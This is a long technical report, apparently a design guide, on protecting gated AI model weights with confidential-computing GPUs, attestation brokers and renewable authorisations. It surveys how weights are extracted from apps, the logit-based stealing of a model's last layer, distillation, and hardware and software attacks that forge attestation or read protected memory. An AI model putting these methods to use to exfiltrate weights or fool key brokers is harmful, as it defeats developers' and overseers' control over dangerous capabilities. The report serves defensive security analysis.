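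When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs running it exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in the eight-GPU Hopper mode to improve performance. Most of this traffic is intermediate results, but it could include weights if the server copies them from one GPU to another.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. StorageReview reports that the system encrypts every connection. Its Vera processors support confidential computing, but NVIDIA lists the feature as unavailable on the older Grace processors, so a Blackwell system built around Grace has no confidential virtual machine in which to decrypt the weights.

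### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Encrypted transfers to a GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 with confidential mode off. The paper doesn't explain why the two encrypted results differ. Adding processor threads didn't help, because each GPU's encrypted connection used only about one processor core at a time. At these speeds, sending a 140-gigabyte model to one GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds with encryption, instead of about three without it. These times don't include file decryption, attestation or starting the virtual machine.

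The server incurs that overhead once per load. The effect of confidential mode on running speed depends heavily on the software. After generating each token, the GPU sends it back to the processor. An ordinary server does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode, standard software left the GPU idle until the copy finished, which reduced throughput by 34% to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed almost all of this loss.

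Each command to the GPU also took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands in each step, adding over two milliseconds. Recording many commands and sending them as one bundle avoids most of that delay.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similarly small losses for the B300 with tuned software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a rented Google Cloud server. Throughput for two models was 15.0% and 17.5% lower than in ordinary mode, the baseline used in the other tests. The paper gives the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed.

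| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200, tuned software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| B300, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| One H100 | 15.0–17.5% |

The four- and eight-GPU figures are for answers of about 2,000 tokens. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%, because encrypted NVLink traffic is heaviest while the model processes the prompt. On the H100, users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't measure where the time was spent, so their results don't show how much of the slowdown came from older hardware and how much from untuned software. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first, then testing with real traffic.

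### Why a check at load time goes stale

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. Suppose the hospital loads its diagnostic model in March. In April, someone finds a flaw in the approved serving software, and in June the hospital's contract ends. The broker will refuse the next load, but the running server already has the plaintext weights, so it could keep serving the model until someone restarts it.

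NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly. Each time, the broker can compare the server's measurements with its current policy and detect that the software is no longer approved or that the contract has ended. It wouldn't detect an intruder who took over an approved program after startup. Restarting the server removes an intruder whose code is only in memory, although they may be able to return through the same flaw. A restart also creates new session keys for the connection to the GPU, and is the only way to change them in the eight-GPU Hopper mode.

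### Renewable authorisation

Siddique explains in his article for the Agentic AI Foundation that the Weight Custody Manifest requires the server to renew its authorisation on a set schedule. If the server misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe its key.

Wiping the key prevents the server from decrypting the file again, but leaves the decrypted weights in GPU memory. A developer should therefore make the server also erase those weights, the data keys and any decrypted tensors in main memory.

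The approved serving program has to carry out these steps, so the rule is only as strong as that program's protection against modification. A gate that checks only a licence can't stop a customer from deleting the rule, but one that uses attestation would withhold the key from the modified program at the next load.

The server also needs a trustworthy way to measure time, since a host operator may be able to set the virtual machine's clock back. The server can send the broker a nonce and receive a signed approval containing that nonce and a duration, such as 24 hours. It then counts the 24 hours on a processor counter that the host can't change, which recent Intel and AMD processors can provide. The count should start when the server sends its request. If it started when the approval arrived, the operator could delay the approval until the old one was about to expire and gain almost another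 day.

A developer who doesn't trust any available counter could limit each approval to a certain number of tokens. The server would have to track the total in protected memory and get a new approval after every restart.

### A revoked customer and a broken broker

Suppose a server renews its approval at noon every day, and each approval lasts 24 hours. The table shows what happens if, shortly before or after Monday's renewal, the developer revokes the customer's access or the broker fails for 24 hours.

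| Event | Starts Monday 11:00 | Starts Monday 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer revokes the customer | Model runs for 1 more hour | Model runs for 23 more hours |
| Broker fails for 24 hours | Honest customer loses 23 hours | Honest customer loses 1 hour |

If access is renewed every N hours, a revoked customer can keep running for up to N hours, or N/2 on average. A broker outage of N hours stops an honest customer for up to N hours, also N/2 on average, plus the time the server takes to pass attestation and reload the model.

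A shorter renewal interval stops revoked customers sooner but makes honest customers more vulnerable to outages of the authorisation service. With hourly renewal, a 24-hour outage would stop every honest customer for at least 23 hours. With weekly renewal, the same outage would interrupt only about one in seven, but a revoked customer could keep using the model for up to a week.

The server can also renew its approval well before it expires. If it tries every hour and each approval lasts 24 hours, an honest customer's server can keep running through a 23-hour outage. When the developer revokes a customer, the broker can send a signed refusal that stops the server within the hour. But a customer who controls the network can block that message. The server can't distinguish a blocked connection from a broken broker, so it will keep running until its last approval expires.

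The lifetime of an approval sets how long a dishonest customer can keep using the model after the developer revokes access. The developer can run brokers at several sites to make outages rarer without giving dishonest customers more time, as long as every broker learns of revocations promptly. A day's delay may be acceptable for an unpaid bill, but even an hour is probably too long if the customer is stealing the weights.

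### Refusing, stopping and recalling

"Revoking access" can mean several things. The developer can *refuse future loads* by having the broker withhold the key, but this affects a server only when it next starts. *Stopping a running session* requires the server to erase the model or shut down when its approval expires or it receives a refusal. No gate can *recall a copy* by making weights unusable after they have left the protected environment.

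Suppose a hospital engineer used a flaw in the serving software to copy the plaintext weights in May. After the contract ends in June, the broker refuses new loads, and the hospital's server stops when its approval expires. The engineer's copy still works because it needs neither the broker nor the original server. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly notes that developers can no longer control weights they have published.

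Pogorelec writes that the Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access if conditions change. Withdrawal applies to future loads and running sessions, but customers and developers could easily assume it also covers copies of the weights. Contracts should say which of these the developer can cut off and how long each takes.

### Why it is hard to prove that memory was wiped

When Python code deletes a variable, the memory becomes available for reuse, but its contents may remain until something overwrites them. PyTorch also keeps freed GPU memory so that it can reuse the space quickly. When optimising a program, a compiler may even remove an explicit instruction to overwrite a key if the program never reads that memory again. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the program has erased its memory.

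A server can send the developer a signed confirmation that it has wiped all keys and weights. Attestation can show that the confirmation came from an approved program, and reviewers can check that the program contains code to overwrite the weights, but neither check shows that the code found every copy. The developer therefore has to trace where the program copies keys and weights before approving it.

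Shutting down the virtual machine gives stronger assurance because the processor destroys the keys to the encrypted main memory, making any ciphertext left in the chips unreadable. But this doesn't erase the readable weights in access-controlled GPU memory. To erase those, the developer relies on the GPU clean-up that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as part of the shutdown.

The host operator can still delay erasure by pausing the virtual machine before its approval expires. The erasing code can't run during the pause, so the weights stay in protected memory. The operator can't use the model during that time, and if the processor's counter keeps running, the server will detect the expired approval when it resumes. But a long pause gives someone with physical access more time to attack the hardware.

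### Swapping a capability unit in and out

A server can keep the main model loaded and add a capability unit only when an authorised user needs it. At the measured speeds, the 98-megabyte GRAM module described earlier would take about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to reach a B200, and the 700-megabyte module from the larger model would take about 0.07 to 0.2 seconds. Getting the key from the broker could easily take longer.

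Swapping whole models adds more delay. Wang, Waqas and Smith cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, which found that models swap more slowly in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping weights on the GPU and not sending them across the encrypted connection while the server is answering requests. Changing modules for every request would go against that advice, but the delay would hardly matter if the server changed them only a few times a day.

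The server could also leave the module in GPU memory and switch it off for users without permission. This is faster, but the encryption no longer enforces the restriction, because the module is already decrypted. An intruder who controlled the serving program could switch the module on.

To unload a GRAM module, the server should finish the requests that use it, then overwrite its weights with zeros or another module's weights. Zeroing the weights has the same effect as deleting the module. Overwriting the weights in place also works well with the recorded command bundles that keep confidential mode fast, because they refer to fixed memory locations. The server must also erase the module's keys and any decrypted copy of the module in main memory.

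The virology module can still affect answers after the server unloads it. Language-model servers store intermediate results from earlier text in a *key-value cache* so that they don't have to process it again. If the server computed those results while the module was on, reusing them can affect later answers. Some servers also share cached results between requests that begin with the same text, so results computed with the module could be used to answer a user who doesn't have permission to use it. The server should therefore clear these results or keep a separate cache for each combination of modules.

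NVIDIA's clean-up at shutdown covers the whole GPU, so using it to remove one module means reloading the main model too. A developer who needs that assurance could run the module on a separate server for authorised users and shut the server down when those users have finished.

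## What an authorised user can still copy or misuse

A customer who passes the authorisation check can run the model and, on an ordinary phone, laptop or server, can usually copy the decrypted weights too. Protected hardware makes copying the weights harder, but customers can still reproduce much of the model's behaviour from its answers alone. The check also does not control how they use those answers.

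### Why control of memory is enough

The argument that an authorised user can always copy the model goes like this:

1. The processor can't run the model without the weights in usable form.
2. The user controls the memory where the processor keeps them.
3. Someone who controls a computer's memory can copy what is in it and use the copy elsewhere.
4. So the user can obtain the weights.

An authorised user can copy the model once it is decrypted, however strong the cipher or strict the check. A customer could pass a passport check and an interview to get the key, then copy the model a minute later.

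In practice, a model's weights must be decrypted before it can run. Computing on encrypted weights would avoid this, but it is too slow. Zhu and colleagues note that one fully encrypted pass through a model with about 100 million parameters takes several minutes. A language model normally makes one pass for every token it writes.

The second premise is plainly true of a server whose owner has administrator rights. It is less obvious for a phone, which normally stops its owner from reading other programs' memory. Owners can sometimes remove these restrictions by jailbreaking the phone, and *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting language models on phones, cites this as a reason that proprietary models leak. *FlexServe* (2026), a similar design, adds that the core of a phone's operating system is large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who takes it over can steal the weights while the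 model runs. An employee with a locked-down work laptop may be unable to read other programs' memory, but the laptop's administrator can. TEEs are the main attempt to make the second premise false even for the machine's owner.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that verifies a signed permission and runs the model only if the signature is valid. A user who has the whole program can delete the check and keep the model. Encrypting the weights protects them until the first authorised load, because a user who deletes the check before then has only ciphertext. After that load, the user can delete the check and keep the decrypted model.

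### What happened in mobile apps

In an early large-scale test, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, searched them for machine-learning models, and tried to recover some of the encrypted models on their own phones.

| Stage | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| In the collection | 46,753 |
| With models that run on the phone | 1,468 |
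| With encrypted models | 866 |
| In the recovery test | 82 |
| Where the model ran during the test | 29 |
| Where the researchers recovered the model | 18 |

So 59% of the apps with models encrypted them, and anyone who downloaded one of the other 602 could simply copy the model out of it. Only 26% of the Google Play apps used encryption, compared with 66% in 360 Mobile Assistant, the larger of the two Chinese stores. The researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps in which a model ran, or 62%. (The paper gives this share as 66%, a figure that *NeuroDeX* (2025), a later study of model recovery, repeats.)

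Some of these apps used a simple load-time check, in which the supplier's software decrypted the model only if it found a valid licence. But the app developers usually shipped the licence with the app, where others could copy it. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one in which 12 companies shared it.

Extra encryption didn't help either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled the files and encrypted the bundle. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The researchers recovered the models from both apps because each app had to fully decrypt its models before using them.

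The 62% isn't an estimate for all encrypted apps. Sun and colleagues chose the Chinese apps for popularity and variety, and many apps never ran their models because they first required a local phone number or bank account. But the researchers deliberately used simple tools and spent at most two hours on each app, so a more determined attacker would probably have recovered more. Because many apps used the same suppliers' models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps. *NeuroDeX* also describes DeMistify, a later tool that extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73% of them running.

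Sun and colleagues told 12 large vendors about the leaks, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model data, but not in a form they could use in practice.

### Obfuscation, single layers and device keys

*Obfuscation* rewrites a program or model so that it is hard to understand but still gives the same results. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI on phones, describes DynaMO, a tool that disguises the weights and links operations together so that correct values appear only when the linked operations run. DynaMO reduced the share of weights that attackers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased memory use by 28.1%. DynaMO's developers had already found that one of their earlier tools failed against someone who watched the model run.

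Huang and colleagues think this weakness applies to obfuscation generally, because an obfuscated model must still compute the original outputs, and the intermediate values it produces help an attacker reconstruct the weights. Sun and colleagues add that an attacker can often use the obfuscated model as it is, without reconstructing the weights.

In theory, obfuscation could do much better. Cheng and colleagues prove that a strong form, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, would be enough to build a model that works properly only with the owner's permission. It would scramble programs so thoroughly that, if two programs behaved identically, nobody could feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. But the proof assumes that such a method exists for the type of model in question. The system they built relies on fingerprints to identify a stolen model afterwards and financial incentives to obey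 the rules, an approach they call "next-day security".

Another idea is to decrypt one layer at a time and erase each after use. A 140-gigabyte model with 80 equal layers would then have only 1.75 gigabytes of readable weights in memory at a time. This limits what leaks through a crash report or a single snapshot of memory. But the model uses every layer for every token, so a user who watches the memory while the model generates one token can collect all 80 layers.

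Repeated decryption would also slow the model for honest customers. At the speed reported for tensorizer, decrypting 140 gigabytes takes a little over four seconds, so if the weights were decrypted again for every token, a 500-token answer for one user would take about 35 minutes. Huang and colleagues describe a system, T-Slices, that loads models piece by piece, but it does so because it runs them inside protected hardware with little secure memory.

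A device-bound key makes the encrypted file useless on any other machine, but it doesn't restrict the weights once the right machine has decrypted them. A copy taken from an ordinary computer's memory will run anywhere. MMGuard, also in Huang and colleagues' survey, addresses this by building the key into the model's calculations. It rewrites an Android model to give correct answers only with a key derived from information about the app and its owner. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup. But the code that derives the key runs on the user's phone, and Huang and colleagues warn that the user can take it apart or modify it.

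These methods make copying more expensive without preventing it. Huang and colleagues describe model theft as "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and software, and for many products that may be enough. The difficulty is that one successful customer can publish the weights for everyone else. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 0.1% chance of including someone who will extract and publish the model. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

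1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A developer therefore has to consider the most capable and motivated customer, who may be far better at this than the average one.

### Apple's files and language models on phones

Apple offers app developers ready-made load-time decryption. According to Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Apple's tools encrypt the model and upload the key to Apple's server. The phone downloads the key when the app first runs, and a heavily obfuscated system called FairPlay decrypts the model.

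Apple has also encrypted some files that contain safety rules for its AI models. In 2025, a programmer using the name BlueFalconHD published *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, which included readable copies of these files and a program for decrypting them. A commenter on a technology forum, trebligdivad, noticed that one file combined many rules for avoiding the subject of death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names.

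The publication shows that the argument about memory applies to anything a device must read in order to use. It doesn't show that anyone copied the language model, because the files didn't contain its weights. Publishing safety rules also lets people look for gaps in them. Another commenter in the same discussion said the list didn't seem to include "unalive", a common online euphemism for death and suicide.

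*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) found that many of Apple's smaller models had no encryption. The study examined 1,137 model files and bundles from iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, including copies of the same model from different devices, and 368 of them had readable weights. These were models for jobs such as sorting text messages, and Apple may not consider them worth protecting. The finding is therefore little evidence of how well Apple's encryption works where Apple uses it.

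The same study shows that a user who controls a device can change a model as well as copy it. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts the user's interactions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and they observed no check that caught the alteration. Authenticated encryption would detect a change to the stored file, but the loader checks for changes only when it decrypts the file, so a user who controls the memory could still change the weights afterwards. This matters if other people rely on the model's answers.

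There is much less evidence about language models. Huang and colleagues found that research on phone models has concentrated on image classification and has hardly examined generative models, so there is no figure comparable to Sun and colleagues' 62%. At one byte per weight, an 8-billion-parameter language model takes up 8 gigabytes, 400 times as much as the largest model Sun and colleagues recovered. Its size makes it slower to copy, but the model has to stay in memory while it answers questions. Some designs disguise the weights before sending them to an ordinary graphics processor, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness common to several of them that lets a device's owner build a close substitute for the model.

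### Why a software-only gate can still be useful

Most people who might copy a model won't search a program's memory for it. If the file is unencrypted, an employee can copy it to a portable drive in a few minutes, perhaps without realising that anyone would object. If it is encrypted, making a usable copy takes skill and deliberate effort, and is harder to explain as a mistake.

Encryption also limits the harm from mistakes, such as a customer uploading the wrong folder to a public website. A software-only gate protects against this about as well as one that uses protected hardware, because the weights leak before anyone has loaded and decrypted them.

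A gate also helps developers charge for their models. Sun and colleagues report that the face-recognition company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. Under such a licence, the supplier can't see how many devices use the model or easily tell whether someone has stolen it. For a smaller product, Face++ charged $10,000 for up to 10,000 online authorisations. Each device had to contact the supplier before using the model, so the supplier could count devices and stop authorising them at the limit.

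Zhu and colleagues point out that small teams often can't afford the private clouds, custom delivery systems and legal agreements that large companies can use to protect their models. The researchers' format needs no special hardware, and a customer can decrypt the weights and run the model with ordinary Python software.

Sending every customer the same ciphertext is convenient, but the decrypted copies are then identical, so the developer can't tell from a leaked copy which customer it came from. The developer could instead give each customer a slightly different version of one small tensor or adapter. This would help against a careless customer, but a careful one might alter or remove the identifying difference. Huang and colleagues warn that people can disrupt the evidence in a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's owner, by converting the model to another format or changing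 how an app handles its inputs and outputs.

Whether this protection is enough depends on how much harm one leak would do. Sun and colleagues' two-hour limit looks very small compared with a licence fee of $50,000 a year, so some customers will have a strong reason to cheat. A company selling a face-recognition model can lose some sales this way and stay in business. A developer who wants to keep a virology module away from the public can't accept even one published copy, and so shouldn't let customers decrypt the module on ordinary machines they control.

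### What a model's answers reveal about its weights

A customer can also learn about a model by sending it prompts. This needs no access to memory, so it works even if the model runs in a TEE or on the developer's own server.

At the end of each step, a language model has a list of internal numbers, which it turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × internal numbers

The model's last layer multiplies a list of internal values by a weight matrix, W, to produce a score for each token. If there are 2,048 internal values and 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, because they all come from the same 2,048 values. Someone who sees enough sets of scores can therefore work out the number of internal values, which is the model's width. They can also recover W, except that its columns remain mixed together in an unknown way.

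With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of its older commercial models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other, but they didn't extract either.

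The last layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 65B, one of the open models that Carlini and colleagues used to test the method, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach earlier layers, because the calculations between layers are too complicated to reverse in the same way.

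The method relied on a feature that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The attack was cheaper when the service also reported the probabilities of likely tokens, but it could work without them. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The developer of a gated model can leave both features out of the approved serving software. If the gate uses attestation, a customer who puts them back will change the software's measurement, and the broker will not release the key.

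### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a customer can also use it to make an unauthorised imitation. The imitation has different weights but behaves similarly on the subjects the training answers covered. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing exact weights through queries is a greater threat than distillation.

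Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can give perfect protection against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. They also give a formula for how many answers are enough to make a good imitation:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

N is the number of answers, d measures how complex the family of possible models is, ε is the acceptable average squared error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and C is a constant. Because ε is squared, halving the acceptable error requires four times as many answers for the same guarantee.

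Cheng and colleagues suggest that a formula for how many answers are enough to imitate a model can help its owner set a limit on how many an authorised user can get. But fewer answers might also be enough. The formula also has an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give an actual limit. Someone who wants to imitate only the model's virology answers would probably need far fewer than someone who wants to copy everything it can do.

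Encrypting the weights can't prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can check who its customers are, limit how much they use the model and look for suspicious patterns in their prompts. If a gated model runs on a customer's server, the developer may never see the prompts. It can still limit how many tokens each renewal of the customer's access covers. But a busy hospital might legitimately need millions of answers a year, and a limit that high could also allow a lot of distillation.

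### Harmful use after an authorised load

Suppose a university laboratory gets access to a virology module for vaccine research. The broker verifies the laboratory's account and server, then releases the key. A researcher then asks the model how to make a virus spread more easily. The authorisation check has worked as intended, and the broker's log contains only a valid key release followed by routine renewals.

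The serving software first needs its own logins and permissions for individual users, because the broker may have authorised one server that 50 people can reach. Without them, access meant for four virologists also goes to everyone else on the laboratory's network.

Refusal training and classifiers can block some harmful requests, but on ordinary hardware a user who copies the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without a classifier. With protected hardware and attestation, the developer can make the classifier part of the approved software, so that the broker withholds the key from any version that lacks it. Even then, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question, and the classifier can't distinguish them from the words alone.

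Cheng and colleagues propose requiring the owner's permission for every use instead of once per load. The user's software sends the owner a value calculated from the prompt, and the owner returns a token that works only for that prompt. They expect this to let owners enforce safety rules before the model answers, but the owner can't judge whether a request is harmful if the value is a cryptographic fingerprint that hides the prompt. The owner can still count requests and charge for them. If the owner sees the prompt itself, a hospital using the model has to send out patient records it wanted to keep in-house.

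NVIDIA's configuration template leaves prompts and answers out of the security logs to protect users' privacy, so a developer who follows it depends on the customer to notice misuse by the customer's own staff. The contract should require the customer to keep records of prompts and answers, and should state who reviews them and when the developer can ask to see them.

The gate reduces the number of people who could misuse the capability. If one person in 10,000 would misuse it, releasing the module to a million people gives it to about 100 people who would. Restricting it to 1,000 people lowers the expected number to 0.1, even if the developer's vetting is no better than choosing at random. But the authorised users are trained virologists with laboratories, who are far more able to act on a dangerous answer than most of the million. The developer therefore needs to vet each of them for more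 than their qualifications, and to keep checking them after issuing the key.

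## What protected hardware does and does not hide

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) stop a host operator with ordinary administrative tools from reading decrypted weights. Since 2025, however, researchers have broken TEEs with devices that cost less than $1,000 and, on some processors, with software alone.

### What NVIDIA's design covers

NVIDIA says its design stops administrators from reading a protected virtual machine's memory or attaching standard debugging tools to it. The design also stops intruders from taking readable weights from the server's storage, or keys from where servers normally store them. People with privileged access to the hosts, storage or network shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control".

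The word "normal" matters, because NVIDIA also lists seven problems that the design doesn't cover. The table gives an example of each for a hospital that runs a developer's diagnostic model on its own server.

| Not covered | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious software from the model's developer | The serving program secretly sends patients' records to the developer |
| Vulnerable serving software | A malformed request makes the program send back part of its memory |
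| Logging by the application | The program writes patients' details to a log that the hospital's technicians can read |
| A compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Someone bribes an employee to approve altered software |
| Side channels | An administrator works out a key from which parts of memory a program uses |
| Physical attack | A technician fits a device between the processor and its memory |
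| Denial of service | An administrator switches the server off |

Malicious software from the developer and careless logging mainly endanger the hospital's data. Switching off the server stops the hospital from using its model but reveals no weights. The other four problems can expose the weights or their keys. Dividing authority over the key broker helps protect against a corrupt administrator, but flaws in the software and hardware remain.

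### Approved software that gives the weights away

If the hospital's approved serving program can save a backup of the model, the administrator can use that function to copy the readable weights from protected memory to an ordinary disk, even when the hardware and attestation work correctly. This requires no money or special skill, so the developer should rule it out before considering exotic attacks on the processor.

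Bugs in protected code are harder to find than functions that export data. The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen* (2026) describes a flaw in a Windows 11 security feature that let researchers with access to the computer run their own code inside a protected area called an enclave. Microsoft fixed it in September 2026. Windows creates this kind of enclave with virtualisation software, not a hardware trusted execution environment (TEE), but a similar bug in a model's loader would be just as serious because code running inside the boundary can read whatever the loader can read.

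A flaw disclosed in October 2026 is closer to the hospital's situation. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reports a critical error in Privasys's enclave-os-virtual, an operating system for confidential virtual machines with and without GPUs. The software didn't properly check the origin of something it received. A broker that had approved a vulnerable version would keep releasing keys to it.

Privasys has released corrected versions, but an update protects the weights only if the developer also removes the old measurement from the approved list. Otherwise the host operator can keep the old version or reinstall it. Servers already running need to lose their approval too, which is another reason to make them renew it regularly.

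### Attacks through the memory modules

An *interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, where it can record or interfere with the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a working version from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

An interposer captures only ciphertext, but chip makers gave up some protections to encrypt more memory. Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine, once supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version raised this to a terabyte by using *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", an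 observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read it from then on. Cryptographic keys can be recovered on the same principle, with more work.

Server TEEs also lack *freshness*, meaning that the processor can't check whether encrypted data is the latest version. If someone blocks a write to memory, the old data stays there and still decrypts correctly (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*).

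Researchers have published four attacks of this kind since autumn 2025. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) compares them. The other two, TEE.fail and DDRop, work on DDR5, the type in current servers.

| Attack | Technology attacked | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | An attestation key |
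| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory, false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | A TDX virtual machine's memory, false attestation on TDX |

SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX. All four attacks require physical access to the server, though not necessarily for long. Extracting the key with WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts TEE.fail at three minutes and notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement is a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for the host operator, who already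 controls the operating system.

DDRop, published in September 2026, needs one brief visit to install an interposer, and the rest of the attack happens in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the server's memory, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. Because the researchers have published their designs, later attackers can skip much of the research.

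De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another party's TDX virtual machine into debugging mode, read its memory in plaintext, and then restored the original settings so that the machine showed no sign of tampering. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation regardless of what software it ran.

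TDX has a stricter memory setting, *cryptographic integrity*, which helps with only part of this. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated reading a victim's memory and switching to debugging mode only under the default setting. The false measurement works under both settings. For a gate, it may be the worse problem, because a broker that accepts the false measurement will send the master key to the attacker's virtual machine.

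### Attacks that need only software

Locking the server room doesn't stop attacks that the host's own software can carry out. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed how an AMD processor routes data internally while its protections were starting up. This let them read and write the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports. *BreakFAST* (2026) reports forging attestation and gaining debugging access on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors in 1 to 25 milliseconds, with 100% accuracy.

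In November 2026 two more attacks on AMD processors became public. *Mior* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, again corrupts the routing during start-up, through a different flaw. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports describing a harmless one. They ran these tests on one Zen 5 chip and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

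Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor. It recovers data that a processor leaves in its cache, a small store of recently used data, when a virtual machine fails to start. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, used it to recover a disk-encryption key, the kind of secret a gate depends on. Their test was easier than a real theft because they had changed the virtual machine to pause when the key was exposed. They say a hypervisor could reach the same point by running an unmodified machine one step at a time.

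AMD treats these software attacks as flaws to fix, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor and BIOS. It has been less willing to fix side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets the host track which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, without seeing the contents. AMD reviewed whether the techniques affect its own products and called them already known, documented and out of scope.

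Side channels can expose weights as well as keys. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of TEE flaws includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. AMD has since added *ciphertext hiding*, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Mior worked with this feature switched on, and TEE.fail avoids it by watching the memory modules directly. The timeline also lists two 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX, TDXdown and Heckler, so the run of AMD flaws in 2026 is only weak evidence that Intel's processors are safer.

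### Reading one machine or deceiving the broker

Some of these attacks expose one machine's memory. Others produce false attestation evidence, and the most serious extract the key that signs it.

| | Reading one machine's memory | Extracting an attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Machine the attacker must break | The one that runs the model | Any that the broker accepts |
| What they can get | The models and keys on that machine | Any model whose release policy the false evidence satisfies |
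| Who gains most | A host operator or dishonest customer | A thief who has the encrypted file but can't reach the server |

A dishonest customer can obtain the weights by reading memory. None of the attacks described here reads GPU memory directly, but the loader has to hold the master key and the data keys in main memory for at least a moment. An attacker who gets the 32-byte master key can decrypt the whole file later on another computer.

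A thief who has a copy of the encrypted file can get the weights without going to the hospital if they extract the attestation key from a second-hand server of a type that the broker accepts. With that key they can sign a report that names the approved software, the broker's nonce and a transport key of their own. The report passes the broker's checks for freshness, matching measurements and channel binding, so the broker sends the master key to an ordinary computer. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still under authorised control.

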